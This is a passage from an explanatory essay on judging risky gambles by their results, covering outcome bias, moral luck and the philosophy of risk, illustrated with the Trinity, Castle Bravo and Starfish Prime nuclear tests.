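By this standard, 24 harmless trials, the Space Shuttle's record before the Challenger disaster, cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 10. Showing by trials alone that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless trials. The approximation fails for very small numbers of trials, but the exact formula still works, and it shows that a single harmless trial rules out only risks greater than 95%.

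The rule assumes that each trial carries the same risk. Suppose engineers run 299 tests of a small version of a machine, which cannot explode, and then one test of the full-sized version, which has a 50% chance of exploding. Half the time, all 300 tests will be harmless, and the rule will give an upper bound of 1%. That bound is correct for the average risk of the 300 tests, which is only 0.17%, but the full-sized machine still has a 50% chance of exploding in the next test. Anyone who counts earlier, less capable AI models as trials of a new one risks the same mistake.

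The trials must also be independent, so that the result of one does not depend on the others or on some condition they share. Suppose an aircraft part fails in very cold winters, which come one year in five. An airline that makes 300 flights in one mild winter has a perfect record, and the rule gives an upper bound of 1%, but the chance that the part will fail the next winter is 20%. The 300 flights amount to little more than one trial of this danger. Different machines can also share a hidden condition, if engineers have cleared them all with the same mistaken calculation.

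When a technology changes between trials, engineers usually decide on each change after seeing how the last version did, so the results of the trials also depend on one another. If they respond to every success by raising the power or trimming the safety margin, the risk grows even as the record of successes makes it look small. An old disaster is also much weaker evidence about a machine that has since been thoroughly redesigned.

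### Are people too hard on failures?

Judging failures harshly is not always a bias, because a failure can be much stronger evidence than a success about the risk that was taken. The earlier example compared a reckless gamble, with a 1 in 20 chance of killing 10,000 people, and a justifiable one, with a 1 in 200 chance. Suppose a judge thinks someone is equally likely to have taken either gamble. A success lowers the probability that it was the reckless one from 50% to 49%, while a disaster raises it to 91%.

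Inferring the risk from the result is sound only when the judge doesn't know the odds. Once an inquiry has reconstructed what the decision-maker knew, the result is no longer useful evidence, and judging the decision more harshly because of it is outcome bias.

A failure such as an explosion makes it far more likely that the risk was high, but the builders made a bad decision only if they knew that or should have known. Sanchirico treats inferring the risk and judging the decision as separate steps, and the second fails when nobody could have known about the danger at the time.

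The conclusion also depends on how safe the judge thought the machine was beforehand. If earlier evidence had made it a million times more likely to be the safe kind than the dangerous kind, it would still be ten times more likely to be the safe kind after one disaster. Such confidence is hardly ever justified for a new technology, because the calculation behind it may contain a mistake.

People may also react to how bad a failure was. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of investigations into hospital accidents, participants assigned more responsibility to staff when the harm was more severe, but did not rate the severe incidents as more avoidable. If they had taken severity as a sign of carelessness, they should have rated those incidents as more avoidable too, so this looks more like bias than inference.

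Sanchirico warns against assuming that removing outcome bias would always improve judgments. An accident can be legitimate evidence of what the defendant knew, and jurors may give that evidence too little weight. If they do, the bias's unjustified harshness could bring them closer to the right answer. Experiments in which the outcome provides no such evidence, such as Baron and Hershey's, cannot show whether this happens.

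Harshness can also keep people from discovering that they were wrong. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) models someone who repeatedly chooses between a short path that may have a snake on it and a long, safe detour. The walker doesn't know how likely a snake is and can learn more only by taking the short path. A perfectly rational walker may take the short path until a snake appears, then switch to the detour. At that point the walker will tend to overestimate the danger and will have no further chance to correct the estimate. A society that abandons a technology after an early accident may likewise be reasoning well and still overestimate the risk.

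Baron and Hershey note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. That habit makes sense when bad decisions usually end badly, but it works poorly when disasters are rare. If 1,000 people take the reckless gamble and 1,000 take the justifiable one, about 50 reckless gambles and 5 justifiable ones end in disaster. Commissions that investigated all 55 would rightly conclude that most disasters follow reckless decisions, but they would never examine the roughly 950 reckless gambles that did not end in disaster.

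## Whether a good result can justify a risk morally

Once a judge knows everything a gambler knew, the result provides no further evidence about the gambler's decision. Some philosophers hold that the result still matters morally, because what happened is part of what the gambler did. If they are right, praising a lucky gamble is not always a mistake.

### Judging acts by what actually happened

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no alternative would have had better consequences. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, uses the name objectivism for the version that counts only actual consequences, however unlikely they were, and lists the English philosopher G. E. Moore among its defenders. On this view, a gamble with a 1 in 20 chance of killing 10,000 people is right if the disaster does not happen and nothing else would have turned out better.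 The same gamble, taken for the same reasons, is wrong if the disaster happens.

Objectivists can argue that morality is about how people actually fare, and the people the gamble saved are alive. On this view, probabilities are only a guide before the facts are known. An objectivist can call the act right without admiring the gambler, who may still have been reckless.

Mason discusses a further argument by the philosopher Peter Graham. A man has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. All his evidence suggests that it isn't six yet, but a friend who knows that it is tells him he ought to turn the light on. What the friend says seems true, so Graham concludes that the man's duty depends on the facts and not on his evidence. Mason replies that the friend is in effect reporting better evidence, and that someone given such advice would naturally ask what the evidence was.

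### Gauguin and the unlucky drivers

In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces in a revised version, the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. The painter cares that he is harming them and cannot know whether he has the talent to succeed. Williams argues that only success can justify his choice.

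Williams considers whether a moral rule could have justified Gauguin's decision to leave his family in advance. A rule that lets great artists leave their families doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know whether he is a great artist. A rule for people who are convinced of their greatness would reward self-delusion. If the rule required that conviction to be reasonable, Williams asks, should Gauguin consult professors of art?

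How the painter fails also matters. If an injury on the journey stops him from ever painting again, he has no justification, but nothing has shown that he was wrong. If he paints for years and the work is poor, the project itself has failed, and he was wrong to leave.

Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, points out that success gives Gauguin only a basis for thinking he was justified, and that his family can still complain. Nagel (1979), in his own *Moral Luck*, objected that if success cannot justify Gauguin to other people, his feelings about his choice need not be moral ones.

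Williams also restricted the argument to projects that give a person's life much of its meaning, so that success shapes the person who later looks back. Many scientists and generals have had such projects, but their gambles put other people in danger, so another of his examples fits them better. A trustee may not gamble with children's money, even if the children would receive all the winnings, and a win does nothing to remove the objection.

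Nagel's argument starts from everyday blame. A driver who neglected to have his brakes checked will blame himself for the death if he can't stop in time and kills someone, but only a little for the neglect if nothing happens. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. Nagel thinks this verdict is a genuine moral judgment, not a passing reaction, because the person can say in advance how it will depend on the result.

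Nagel extends this to politics. The Decembrists, who led a revolt against the Russian tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. Since they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the troops they had persuaded to join them. But Nagel also writes that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right".

He leaves the problem unsolved. It seems obvious that we should judge people only for what they can control, a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. But luck also affects people's temperaments and the situations they face, so applying the principle consistently leaves hardly anything to judge. Anyone who uses it to dismiss the difference between the two drivers has to explain why it should not also excuse people for having a cruel nature.

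According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. The driver who kills a child is responsible for more things than the lucky driver, including a death, but he is not more to blame. Zimmerman thus accepts part of Nagel's observation but denies that luck makes anyone a worse person.

Experiments by Kneer and Machery, also described there, lend some support to Zimmerman's view. People who compared two cases that differed only in their outcomes tended to blame both characters equally. People who read only one case blamed the character more when the harm was greater, almost entirely because they judged the character more negligent. Much of the apparent belief in moral luck may therefore come from people guessing from the outcome how careful someone was, which they no longer need to do once they know the facts.

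### A drug that is certainly not the best

In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson published a well-known objection to judging acts by their actual results. In his example, a doctor can give a patient one of three drugs. Drug B will certainly help him, though not perfectly. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot find out which is which. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigns illustrative values to the outcomes. The last column of the table assumes that A is the cure.

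| Choice | Possible results | Expected value | Actual value if A is the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 | +100 |
| Drug B | +75 for certain | +75 | +75 |
| Drug C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 | −100 |
| No treatment | −50 for certain | −50 | −50 |

Expected value works like expected loss but counts benefits as well as harms. For drug A it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100), which is 0. Drug B has the highest expected value, and most people agree that the doctor should prescribe it.

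The doctor knows that either A or C would do better than B, so she cannot be choosing B as her best guess at the act with the best actual result. Yet B is the sensible choice, which undermines the objectivist idea that probabilities are only a guide to that act.

A would be worth choosing if she learned enough to be more than 87.5% sure that it was the cure, because 0.875 × 100 − 0.125 × 100 = 75. If a death counted as −1,000 instead of −100, she would need to be about 98% sure.

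Suppose the doctor prescribes A without learning anything more, and the patient recovers completely. Jackson returned to the case in a comment on the philosopher Michael Smith's work, published in the same journal issue as Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). He insists that taking unjustified risks with people's lives is immoral, even when one gets away with it.

### Objective and subjective rightness

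An act is objectively right if it is the best one given all the facts, including any that nobody knows at the time. Mason distinguishes two other standards that allow for what people don't know. An act is prospectively right if a reasonable person would choose it on the evidence available, which is close to what decision quality measures. It is subjectively right if the person doing it believes it is right.

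These standards serve different purposes. If the doctor later learns that the patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that A would have been the right drug, and this will help her treat the next patient. Her employer wants to know whether she makes reasonable choices, so it should ask what was prospectively right. The subjective standard is useful for judging a person's conscience. An engineer who sincerely believes a machine is safe because he never did the calculations passes the subjective test but fails the prospective one.

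Jackson rejects the view that the doctor ought to give A in one sense and B in another, because people who disagree about what she ought to do are disagreeing about ethics. Labelling the two answers leaves open which one she should act on.

Jackson and others have defended ex ante standards because people can follow them, unlike an instruction to do whatever will turn out best. Feldman, an objectivist, replies that expected value is even harder to work out than actual value. A real doctor could choose from at least 24,000 prescription drugs, as well as combinations of them, and each choice has thousands of possible outcomes, each needing a value and a probability.

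Mason agrees that ease of use is a poor argument, since people who reason badly cannot work out what a reasonable person would do either. She argues instead that the doctor should not take a substantial risk of killing her patient, and so should choose B. If that is why B is right, the risk helps determine what is right, whatever happens afterwards. Feldman's difficulty is also smaller for someone judging a past gamble, because records often show which few options people seriously considered.

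### Dangers that never arrive

The patient who took drug A may have a complaint if the doctor never told him about the risk, even if he recovered completely and never found out. Whether she wronged him is separate from whether she chose well, because a doctor could make a sensible bet with a patient's life and still owe him the chance to refuse it.

Sven Ove Hansson argues in his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk* that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair exchange of risks that works to their advantage. This condition doesn't depend on the outcome, so people exposed outside such an exchange have a complaint even if no harm follows.

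The legal philosopher John Oberdiek has proposed that people who are put at risk lose something even if they are never harmed, because the risk closes off options that would otherwise have been safe. A trap across a path similarly limits where people can safely walk, even if they happen to go another way.

Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, has argued against treating a risk as a harm in itself. The patient is as healthy as if an all-knowing doctor had treated him, and his life has gone no worse. It is hard to say he was even in danger, because Drug A was always going to cure him and the 50% chance of death reflected only the doctor's ignorance.

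But a person can be wronged without being harmed. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and brings it back undamaged, you can still object, even though you have lost nothing. The doctor likewise risked the patient's life without his permission, and her ignorance makes this worse, because for all she knew she was giving him poison.

The comparison with the car is less convincing for tiny risks. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and if every passing car wronged them, being wronged would hardly matter. Hansson's exception for fair exchanges covers many of these cases, but people can still disagree about which exchanges are fair.

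Later generations may be glad that someone took a risk, but that does not replace the consent of the people exposed to it. Consent has to come from the person exposed, before the exposure and with some knowledge of the danger. A patient's grandchildren, for example, cannot consent to an experimental treatment on his behalf. Even thanks from people who were themselves exposed come too late to count as consent, and after a disaster many of those with the most reason to object would be dead.

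Benefits to later people can still count in favour of a gamble, weighted by how likely people could reasonably have thought them at the time. They affect whether the risk was worth taking, but not whether the people exposed to it agreed. Williams makes a similar point about politics. The rest of us may accept a leader's justification for an act that injured some people, but nobody can demand that the injured accept it too.

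### A secret test beside a city

Suppose a ministry has to test a chemical process for making a medicine, and the test always releases a cloud of poison. If the ministry holds the test beside a city, the medicine will save 600 lives, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the wind will carry the cloud over the city, killing 10,000 people. A test in a distant desert would endanger nobody, but the medicine would save only 500 lives because of the delay. The ministry holds the test beside the city without telling anyone there, and the wind blows the cloud out to sea.

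Everyone can agree that the choice saved 100 more people than the desert test would have. An objectivist adds that an act is right if it has the best actual result, and concludes that the ministry acted rightly. Jackson and Mason would reject that premise. Testing beside the city had an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so the ministry could expect a net loss of 400 lives, whereas the desert test would have saved 500.

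An objectivist can accept this arithmetic and agree that the officials were reckless. The remaining disagreement is about whether a reckless choice that happened to have the best result was a wrong act or a right act by reckless people. This disagreement matters in practice if the ministry is about to hold another such test. The next test beside the city will probably turn out better than a desert test, because the wind leaves the city unharmed 9 times in 10, so officials who do whatever is most likely to be objectively right will choose the city again. On average that choice loses 400 lives, whereas the desert test would save 500. Feldman reports that some utilitarians avoid this problem by keeping actual results as the standard of rightness but using expected value to decide what to do.

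How much the officials are to blame depends on a different premise, that people are to blame only for what they control. Since nobody controls the wind, anyone who accepts this premise must blame the officials as much as if the city had been poisoned. Zimmerman would add that they are responsible for fewer deaths. Nagel would point out that we would condemn them far more if 10,000 people had died. He also thinks that no result can justify some risks, and a 1 in 10 chance of killing so many people may be one of them.

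If a wrong requires a harm, the ministry did not wrong the residents. Hansson's principle implies that the ministry did wrong them, unless the test was part of a fair exchange of risks that worked to their advantage. Gauguin's kind of justification does not help the officials, because they were gambling with other people's lives, much as the trustee gambles with the children's money.

If the chance that the wind would carry the cloud over the city were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from the test beside the city would be 10 lives, 90 fewer than from the alternative. Someone who judges only by expected lives lost would then have to approve of the test, even if the wind turned and 10,000 people died. An objectivist would condemn the test if that happened and approve of it otherwise.

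Hansson's question about the residents would still need an answer whichever way the wind blew. If they were as likely as anyone else to need the medicine, and other cities bore similar risks in turn, the ministry could argue that the exchange was fair. But because the test was secret, the residents had no chance to dispute it.

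## Right answers and reliable calculations: three nuclear tests

A safety calculation can reach a true conclusion by poor reasoning, just as someone can read the correct time from a stopped clock without having grounds to trust it. A test without an accident confirms the conclusion but not the reasoning. To judge such a test by what was known beforehand, a historian has to ask what the calculation rested on and whether the people who ordered the test had good reason to rely on it.

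Early American nuclear tests can be studied more closely than most gambles, because physicists recorded many of their predictions and some failed. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | The explosion will not ignite the atmosphere. | It did not. |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | The bomb will release about 6 megatons. | It released about 15 megatons. |
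| Starfish Prime, 1962 | The explosion will not affect the natural radiation belts around the Earth. | It created a new belt that damaged satellites. |

### How the air could have caught fire

Teller's worry in 1942 was about fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, rather than ordinary burning. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei normally stay apart because their positive charges repel each other. At a high enough temperature, some collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the reaction could spread, in the worst case through the whole atmosphere.

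A fire spreads through damp wood only if the burning part makes heat faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied the same test to air in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. They divided the energy that the hot air would lose each second by the energy that fusion would produce, and called the result the safety factor. As long as the safety factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

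Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the most dangerous case wherever they were unsure. They supposed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, that each fusion released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV, a unit for the energy of single particles), and that all of that energy stayed in the air nearby.

For the energy losses, they counted the X-rays that fast electrons give off when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Wiescher and Langanke contrast this with the inside of the Sun, where radiation takes millions of years to get out and fusion can keep going.

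The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature the three considered, by a factor of thousands at lower temperatures, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, whereas real bombs heat the air to a few million degrees.

A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if a bomb could reach that temperature, so the report also estimated how much energy that would take. The fastest nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose them and cool. Heating a ball 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV takes roughly 10^33 MeV of energy. The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons, or 5 × 10^26 MeV, which is two million times too little. The three also thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, which raises the shortfall to a factor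 of about 200 million. In a ball of gas large enough to be dangerous, the X-rays would also pick up energy from electrons on their way out, so the air would cool faster still.

The report ended less confidently. It mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than the three had analysed (quoted in Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). They thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactivity.

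Worst-case assumptions protect a calculation against wrong numbers. If nitrogen fuses a tenth as readily as assumed, the conclusion gets stronger. But they don't protect it against a process that nobody thought to include, and the "distant probability" concerned such a process.

### What the physicists had worked out before the test

The 1946 report came out thirteen months after Trinity, although some popular accounts date it to six months before the test. The report can justify the test only if the physicists had already worked out the same reasoning by July 1945.

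In his 1991 interview with Scientific American, Bethe recalled that he worked on the problem in 1942 and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, soon agreed. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Bethe maintained that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test.

Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later, but the laboratory's records, which its staff compiled soon after the war, support him. Early in the project, physicists there calculated that at 3 MeV the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was more than 100 times what they expected from a fission bomb. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943.

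The main argument, that air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, was in place well before the Trinity test. It is less clear how many of the refinements were. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest chance of even a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to make the earlier test look riskier. Still, he wrote this only three months after Trinity, so he is unlikely to have misremembered.

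Accounts also disagree about when Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, the Chicago physicist who was his superior. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the visit to July 1943. Bethe put it in 1942, as do Wiescher and Langanke. The earlier date fits better, since Bethe remembered Oppenheimer leaving soon after Teller first raised the idea.

In his memoir *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the relevant experiments were not done until the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and other nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, remembered that for security reasons nobody told him directly why anyone wanted them. The results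 showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in the magazine *American Weekly*. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. Kent cites her interview directly and gives the same figure. The addendum to the *Scientific American* interview gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

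If the three-in-a-million figure had been real, it would have been both a risk estimate made at the time and a risk threshold. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it implies an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, not counting anyone born later. Someone who believed that the bomb would shorten the war by a few weeks might have accepted that, but someone who counted all future generations would have reached a far larger number and probably refused.

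Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. It compares rates of energy gain and loss, and if the loss is always greater, the reaction fails every time. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and Kent thinks Compton would have corrected her if she had unfairly accused him of gambling with the future of humanity. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure and considered a risk of that size borderline acceptable.

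Bethe explained Compton's figure differently over the years. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere. In 1991 he said that Compton had never seen the calculations, so the idea still haunted him. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". These explanations are not fully consistent, but in all of them the figure has no calculation behind it.

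Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. That comparison made sense in 1942, when the Allies feared a German bomb. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative to taking that risk.

### Was Trinity a gamble?

John Horgan, who interviewed Bethe for Scientific American, asked him whether the danger of igniting the atmosphere had crossed his mind at the Trinity test. Bethe said it hadn't. He was worried that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. The repulsion between nuclei was already among the best understood facts in physics, and the calculation left a huge safety margin even with assumptions chosen to favor ignition. Kent, who is critical of how physicists handle catastrophic risks, also accepts that the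 analysis fairly definitively ruled this one out.

Others on the project were less sure. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the bomb programme, was stunned at the test by how long the light lasted. His first thought was that something had gone wrong and the atmosphere had caught fire. People near him had been joking about the possibility a few minutes earlier. Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear persisted through later tests as bombs grew more powerful.

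In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater explosion in the Pacific, which he feared might start fusion in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He objected that nobody has enough imagination to foresee everything that might happen in unexplored territory, so even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe needed a much stronger defence than the one he had heard.

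Bridgman's objection does not depend on any error in Bethe's physics. An argument that ignition is impossible may itself be mistaken. Philosophers and risk researchers later put this problem into a formula, using particle colliders as their example. For Trinity, the chance of such a mistake was small, since several able physicists had worked on the problem. It was hard to call zero, because they all belonged to the same secret project and relied on the same unmeasured reaction rates.

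The success of the New Mexico test does little to settle the disagreement, because even people who took the danger seriously expected the atmosphere to survive. The outcome would have been the same if a general had approved the test for a bad reason.

Evidence about the steps of the argument is more useful. The Oak Ridge measurements tested its weakest premise and showed that the physicists had erred on the safe side. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton "Tsar Bomba" of 1961, 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, did not ignite the air either. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and water with about twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses relatively easily.

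This shows that Bethe was right, and the record from before the test suggests that he also had good grounds. Compton's grounds were worse. If Bethe's account is correct, Compton never read the calculations that answered the problem Oppenheimer had brought him, and he remembered approving the test because of a number that nobody had calculated. Two people can therefore support the same decision and correctly expect the same result, even if only one of them has good grounds.

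It also matters whether the question reached political leaders. In Germany it reached Hitler. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his armaments minister, Albert Speer, who recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the Manhattan Project's scientists ever raised the question with civilian leaders in Washington. The scientists may have thought there was nothing left to report.

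### Castle Bravo and the missing megatons

On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion heats and compresses a second stage, where fusion supplies much of the energy. Castle Bravo was the first test of an American hydrogen bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15, the largest of any American nuclear test.

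The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. Natural lithium is a mixture of two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. According to this explanation, the designers expected the lithium-7 to do nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too, producing tritium and a spare neutron that can start further reactions. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives this explanation, as do popular histories of the hydrogen bomb and some internal Los Alamos documents.

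Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that this story is false. The two Los Alamos scientists reviewed the early measurements and found that lithium-7 had indeed been poorly understood. A paper published on the day of the test put the chance of producing tritium in this way, for one version of the reaction, at about a seventh of the modern value. By July 1954 a colleague at Los Alamos had raised the estimate more than sixfold, to almost the right figure, and this timing made the story easy to believe.

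But when scientists at Los Alamos ran the bomb through modern computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions added little to its yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure. Few surviving documents show how the designers resolved the discrepancy, so the true cause may never be known. Outsiders cannot check the new calculation because the design is still secret, but agreement between two rival laboratories makes it fairly credible.

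In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considers Bravo alongside the ignition question. He observes that American physicists made two major thermonuclear calculations and got one right and one wrong. Ord does not conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%, but he considers this record far too poor to stake humanity's future on.

The new finding doesn't change his tally, since the prediction for Bravo was wrong whatever the reason, but it does make the comparison less telling. If the designers had overlooked a reaction, Bravo would have been an example of what the 1946 report could not rule out, a process missing from the analysis. Without the lithium-7 explanation, nobody knows whether they missed a process or merely used a poor number, and worst-case assumptions protect well against poor numbers.

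The two calculations also had different aims. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, which can easily be wrong in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they pushed every doubtful number the same way. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two and a half, would have exceeded their margin of 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature but made almost no difference to the many-million-fold energy shortfall.

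Ord's warning still applies to anyone who treats a best estimate as an upper limit. A plan to protect people from Bravo needed to allow for the largest plausible yield, plus some margin for mistakes in the calculation.

Hindsight bias may also help explain why the lithium-7 story has lasted. Once people can name the mistake, the surprise looks avoidable, and a single overlooked isotope is easier to remember than an admission that nobody knows. The explanation matters for judging the designers, because ignoring a reaction they could have measured would count against them much more than using a crude model of matter under conditions that no laboratory could reproduce.

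### Who paid for Bravo

The wind also changed and carried radioactive fallout over inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands instead of over the open sea. The Americans evacuated the islanders, some of whom later suffered terrible health problems. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its crew came home sick, with a cargo of radioactive tuna, and one of them later died. According to Wellerstein, people still dispute whether the radiation or the treatment killed him.

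A smaller yield would not have removed the danger. A six-megaton explosion close to the ground would also have thrown up a great deal of fallout, and the wind would have carried it the same way. So the decision to fire can look bad even if the yield was a genuine surprise.

The Atomic Energy Commission knew that fallout could travel far. Its predecessors had mapped the plume from Trinity in some detail, and from 1951 it mapped plumes from many tests in Nevada. In the Pacific it generally measured only the fallout that went upwind. When it tested the 10.4-megaton Ivy Mike device in 1952, the wind blew most of the fallout north over empty sea. The official map showed only the small part that had gone south, so it made the contamination look far more local than it was.

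Ivy Mike was thus a near miss that left almost no trace in the records. Dillon and Tinsley, whose experiments are described earlier, argued that managers tend to count such events as successes. The commission also had not collected the data that would have shown how close the danger was. Wellerstein suspects that the commission would not have mapped Bravo's plume so well either if the fallout had stayed over the ocean.

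The Marshallese had no say in the decision and could expect nothing from the weapon in return for the danger. At a closed hearing after the accident, Representative James Van Zandt remarked that "the natives ought to benefit" because they had had "a couple of good baths". Later accounts sometimes presented the islanders' free medical care as a benefit too. Wellerstein accepts that some people regard the islanders' suffering as a necessary sacrifice for security, but thinks they should first ask the people who were sacrificed.

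### Starfish Prime

In 1958 the physicist James Van Allen discovered belts of fast charged particles that the Earth's magnetic field holds around the planet. When the United States announced plans for large nuclear explosions at high altitude in 1962, scientists in several countries worried that the blasts would disrupt the belts. President Kennedy told a news conference before the test that Van Allen expected no effect, and joked that Van Allen's word should count because it was his belt.

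On 9 July 1962 the military exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Hoerlin (1976) describes the effects in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, a review for Los Alamos. Most of the debris streamed along the Earth's magnetic field lines and into the upper atmosphere, or stayed near the burst at first. A small percentage rose to 1,000 or 2,000 kilometres and beyond. The explosion also filled that region with electrons, which stayed trapped in a belt so intense and long-lasting that it surprised the physicists. The electromagnetic pulse briefly put out a system of street lights on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

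Nobody expected the damage to satellites either. Hoerlin counts three that were damaged. Popular histories usually count six or more, partly because they include satellites that failed months later, such as Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion. Fast electrons gradually ruin solar panels and electronics, so it is not always clear which failures the bomb caused. The test was American, but one of the satellites it damaged was Ariel 1, Britain's first.

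The physicists already had some experience with artificial radiation belts, which the three small Argus explosions of 1958 had created on purpose. But those bombs had yields of only 1 to 2 kilotons. Starfish was about a thousand times as powerful and reached different heights, so Argus was a poor guide to its effects.

Fourteen years later, Hoerlin judged that scientists had learned a vast amount from the artificial belts. He believed that early apprehension in the United States and Britain had given way to a more positive view of the scientific benefits. He was not a neutral judge, since he worked for the laboratory that built many of the bombs, but the scientific gains were real.

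Those gains were also a lucky result of a failed prediction. Starfish was partly a scientific experiment, so the planners can take credit for the gains to the extent that they hoped to learn from the test, but not for the belt's intensity, which the people who reassured the public had not foreseen. If astronauts had been in a low orbit through the new belt that month, the same mistake might have had a much worse result, and people would now judge the reassurance very differently.

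An earlier pair of tests shows a better way to handle ignorance. Before the Teak explosion of 1958, experts from Livermore and the RAND Corporation tried to predict how much heat would reach the ground beneath it. In June 1957 Duane Sewell of Livermore wrote that they could not find a model they trusted "with any degree of confidence". Another known danger was that the flash could burn the eyes of people far away. The organisers moved the test from Bikini to remote Johnston Island.

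Even so, they did not get everything right. Two servicemen suffered severe eye burns from accidental exposure during the high-altitude tests. The scientists had expected no heat damage from Teak, but afterwards they saw birds hopping around the docks, blind or unable to dive for fish because the heat had stripped the oil from their feathers. For the next test, Orange, the organisers laid a smoke screen over the nearby bird refuge. Their calculations were no better than those for Starfish, but they admitted this and chose a site where mistakes would hurt fewer people.

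### Downwind of Trinity

The danger of ignition made Trinity famous, and because ignition did not happen, people often describe the test as a success. For families in New Mexico, the more immediate danger was fallout. Hirschfelder and Magee had warned before the test that dust might force the evacuation of nearby towns. The army had soldiers ready to evacuate people but never gave the order. Nobody had told residents what the dust was, so they went on drinking water from cisterns and eating food grown on land where it had settled.

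There are few measurements from people's homes or bodies, so scientists have had to reconstruct the exposure decades later. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues (2023) combined modern weather data with a model of how the cloud spread, and estimated that the fallout reached 46 American states, Canada and Mexico within ten days. That does not mean the dose was high everywhere; the heaviest exposure was in New Mexico, close to the site.

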